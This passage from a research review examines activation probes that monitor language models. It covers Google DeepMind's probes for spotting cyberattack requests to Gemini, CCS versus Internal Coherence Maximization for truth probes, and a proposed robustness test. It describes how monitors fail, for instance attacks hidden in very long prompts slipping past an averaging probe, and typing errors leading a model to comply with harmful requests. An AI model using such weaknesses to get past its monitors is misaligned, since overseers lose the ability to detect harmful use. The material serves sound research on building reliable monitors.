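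They also used another language model to check whether the edits preserved the prompts' meaning. It judged that the tested models had interpreted 94.6% of the edited prompts the same way as the originals. But heavy typing errors sometimes made a model comply with a harmful request it had previously refused. In such cases, a changed probe score may reflect a real change in how the model handled the request.

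The choice of probe can affect research findings as well as monitoring. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main analyses with two simpler probes. A support vector machine largely reproduced the results, but a mass-mean probe did so less consistently. A conclusion that depends on the type of probe needs more support than one that holds across several types, although this result doesn't show that mass-mean is less accurate.

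### What Google tested for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, used one dataset to pick the best run and its threshold, and then tested it on different kinds of data, including long prompts, conversations with several turns, and attempts to disguise an attack.

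The table compares four of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. The last two probes listed are attention probes, which learn which tokens to weight most.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
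| linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| attention over the whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

No probe was best on every measure. The first linear probe failed to detect attacks in long prompts because it averages the score over every token. These prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, so a 100-token attack made up only about 0.01% of the tokens averaged. A probe that used the highest moving average instead found nearly all of these attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

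Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that used attention within short windows over a variant with slightly lower test error but much less certain results. They therefore gave some weight to reliability as well as average performance. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The probe's design affected the weighted error much more than the random start did. Switching from the average linear probe to the best design reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.025, while choosing the best run instead of a typical one reduced it by a median of 0.003.

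Sending uncertain cases to a language model gave better results still. The probe classifies the prompts it scores very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. If an update shifted the probe's scores, the share of prompts passed on would change, so a sudden change in that share could give early warning of the shift.

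These tests changed the inputs but not the model, so they don't show whether a probe for one version of Gemini would work on the next. Google already chose its probes partly for robustness, but only robustness to new prompts.

### Newer alternatives to CCS

An overseer without labels may not need CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a consistent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations.

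ICM starts by labelling a few examples at random, usually eight. It then picks another example, shows the model the ones already labelled, and takes the label that the model considers most likely. If two labels contradict each other, such as "true" for two different answers to the same maths problem, the algorithm looks for a consistent pair. It scores the whole set with

*U* = α Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

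where *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two parts. The score is high when the model can predict each label from the others. ICM keeps a new label if it raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search continues. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The comparison of ICM with CCS covered three tasks: judging whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, whether maths solutions were correct, and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The last column gives results for the same models after fine-tuning on existing labels. For the third task, individual human annotators provided those labels.

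| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| helpful and harmless replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM was 10 to 28 points more accurate than CCS, even though Wen and colleagues used CCS's best layer and the more accurate of the two ways to read its direction. Besides the way each method finds labels, the comparison also reflects a difference in what was trained, since CCS trains a small linear probe and ICM's figures come from fine-tuning a whole model.

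ICM still depends on the concept being prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the "better" of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", ICM did no better than guessing. CCS has a similar problem when features other than truth are prominent. ICM is less sensitive to wrong initial labels. In a test on TruthfulQA, labelling all the initial examples wrongly reduced its accuracy only moderately.

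A fine-tuned classifier that reads text doesn't use the monitored model's activations, so updating that model can't make the classifier outdated in the way it can a probe. But the classifier needs a separate run for every input, and it can't detect a difference between what the updated model writes and what it represents internally. An overseer could instead use ICM's labels to train a logistic-regression or mass-mean probe, then reuse them to retrain the probe after each update. Wen and colleagues did not test this, but it would combine training without human labels with the greater stability of a supervised probe.

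### A test that would settle the comparison

Duan's study is a good model for a direct comparison, because it used many updates and fixed its definitions of failure before the full run. A version for truth probes would need to include the following:

| Part of the test | What to include |
|---|---|
| Methods | logistic regression with weak and strong regularisation, mass-mean, TTPD, and CCS with PA-CCS measures |
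| Numerical noise | several batch sizes and number formats |
| Compression | 8, 4 and 2 bits, and pruning of different shares of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | small to large amounts of training on general text, honesty data and false facts |
| New releases | base to chat model, and one chat model to the next |
| Inputs | negation, typing errors, new topics and misleading context |
| Versions of each probe | frozen, frozen with a new threshold, and refit |
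| Controls | a text-only classifier, meaningless replacements for "not", and repeated runs without an update |

Every method should be trained on the same affirmative and negated statements, and the supervised probes should also have a version that takes contrast pairs as input. Otherwise, differences in the results could come from the training data rather than the methods.

The results should include AUROC, the true- and false-positive rates at the old threshold, and the share of verdicts that changed, split into those that became right and those that became wrong. For CCS, the researchers must decide which end of the direction means "true" before looking at the test labels. Choosing the more accurate end afterwards would make a reversed probe look only modestly worse, because an AUROC of 0.2 would be reported as 0.8.

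The test also needs more statements than the usual datasets contain. With 177 false statements, a measured false-positive rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%. With 5,000 false statements, the standard error falls to 0.14 points.

The number of random starts matters most for refit CCS probes. Schouten and Bloem found a standard deviation of 14 points between runs on SNLI. With that much variation, comparing five runs before an update with five after it would give a standard error of about 9 points. Thirty runs on each side would reduce that to under 4. Frozen probes need fewer runs because each one is compared with its own results from before the update.

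Most of this would take fairly little compute. Each version of the model has to process each statement only once, because every probe can use the same stored activations. For 10,000 statements and a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, storage takes about 2.6 gigabytes per version at 16 bits. Fine-tuning the models would take more compute, especially since each kind of fine-tuning should have several independent runs.

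If one method lost the least accuracy under most updates and started out about as accurate as the others, robustness would be a good reason to choose it. If the methods' ranking changed from one update to the next, an overseer would do better to test the available probes on each new version of the model.
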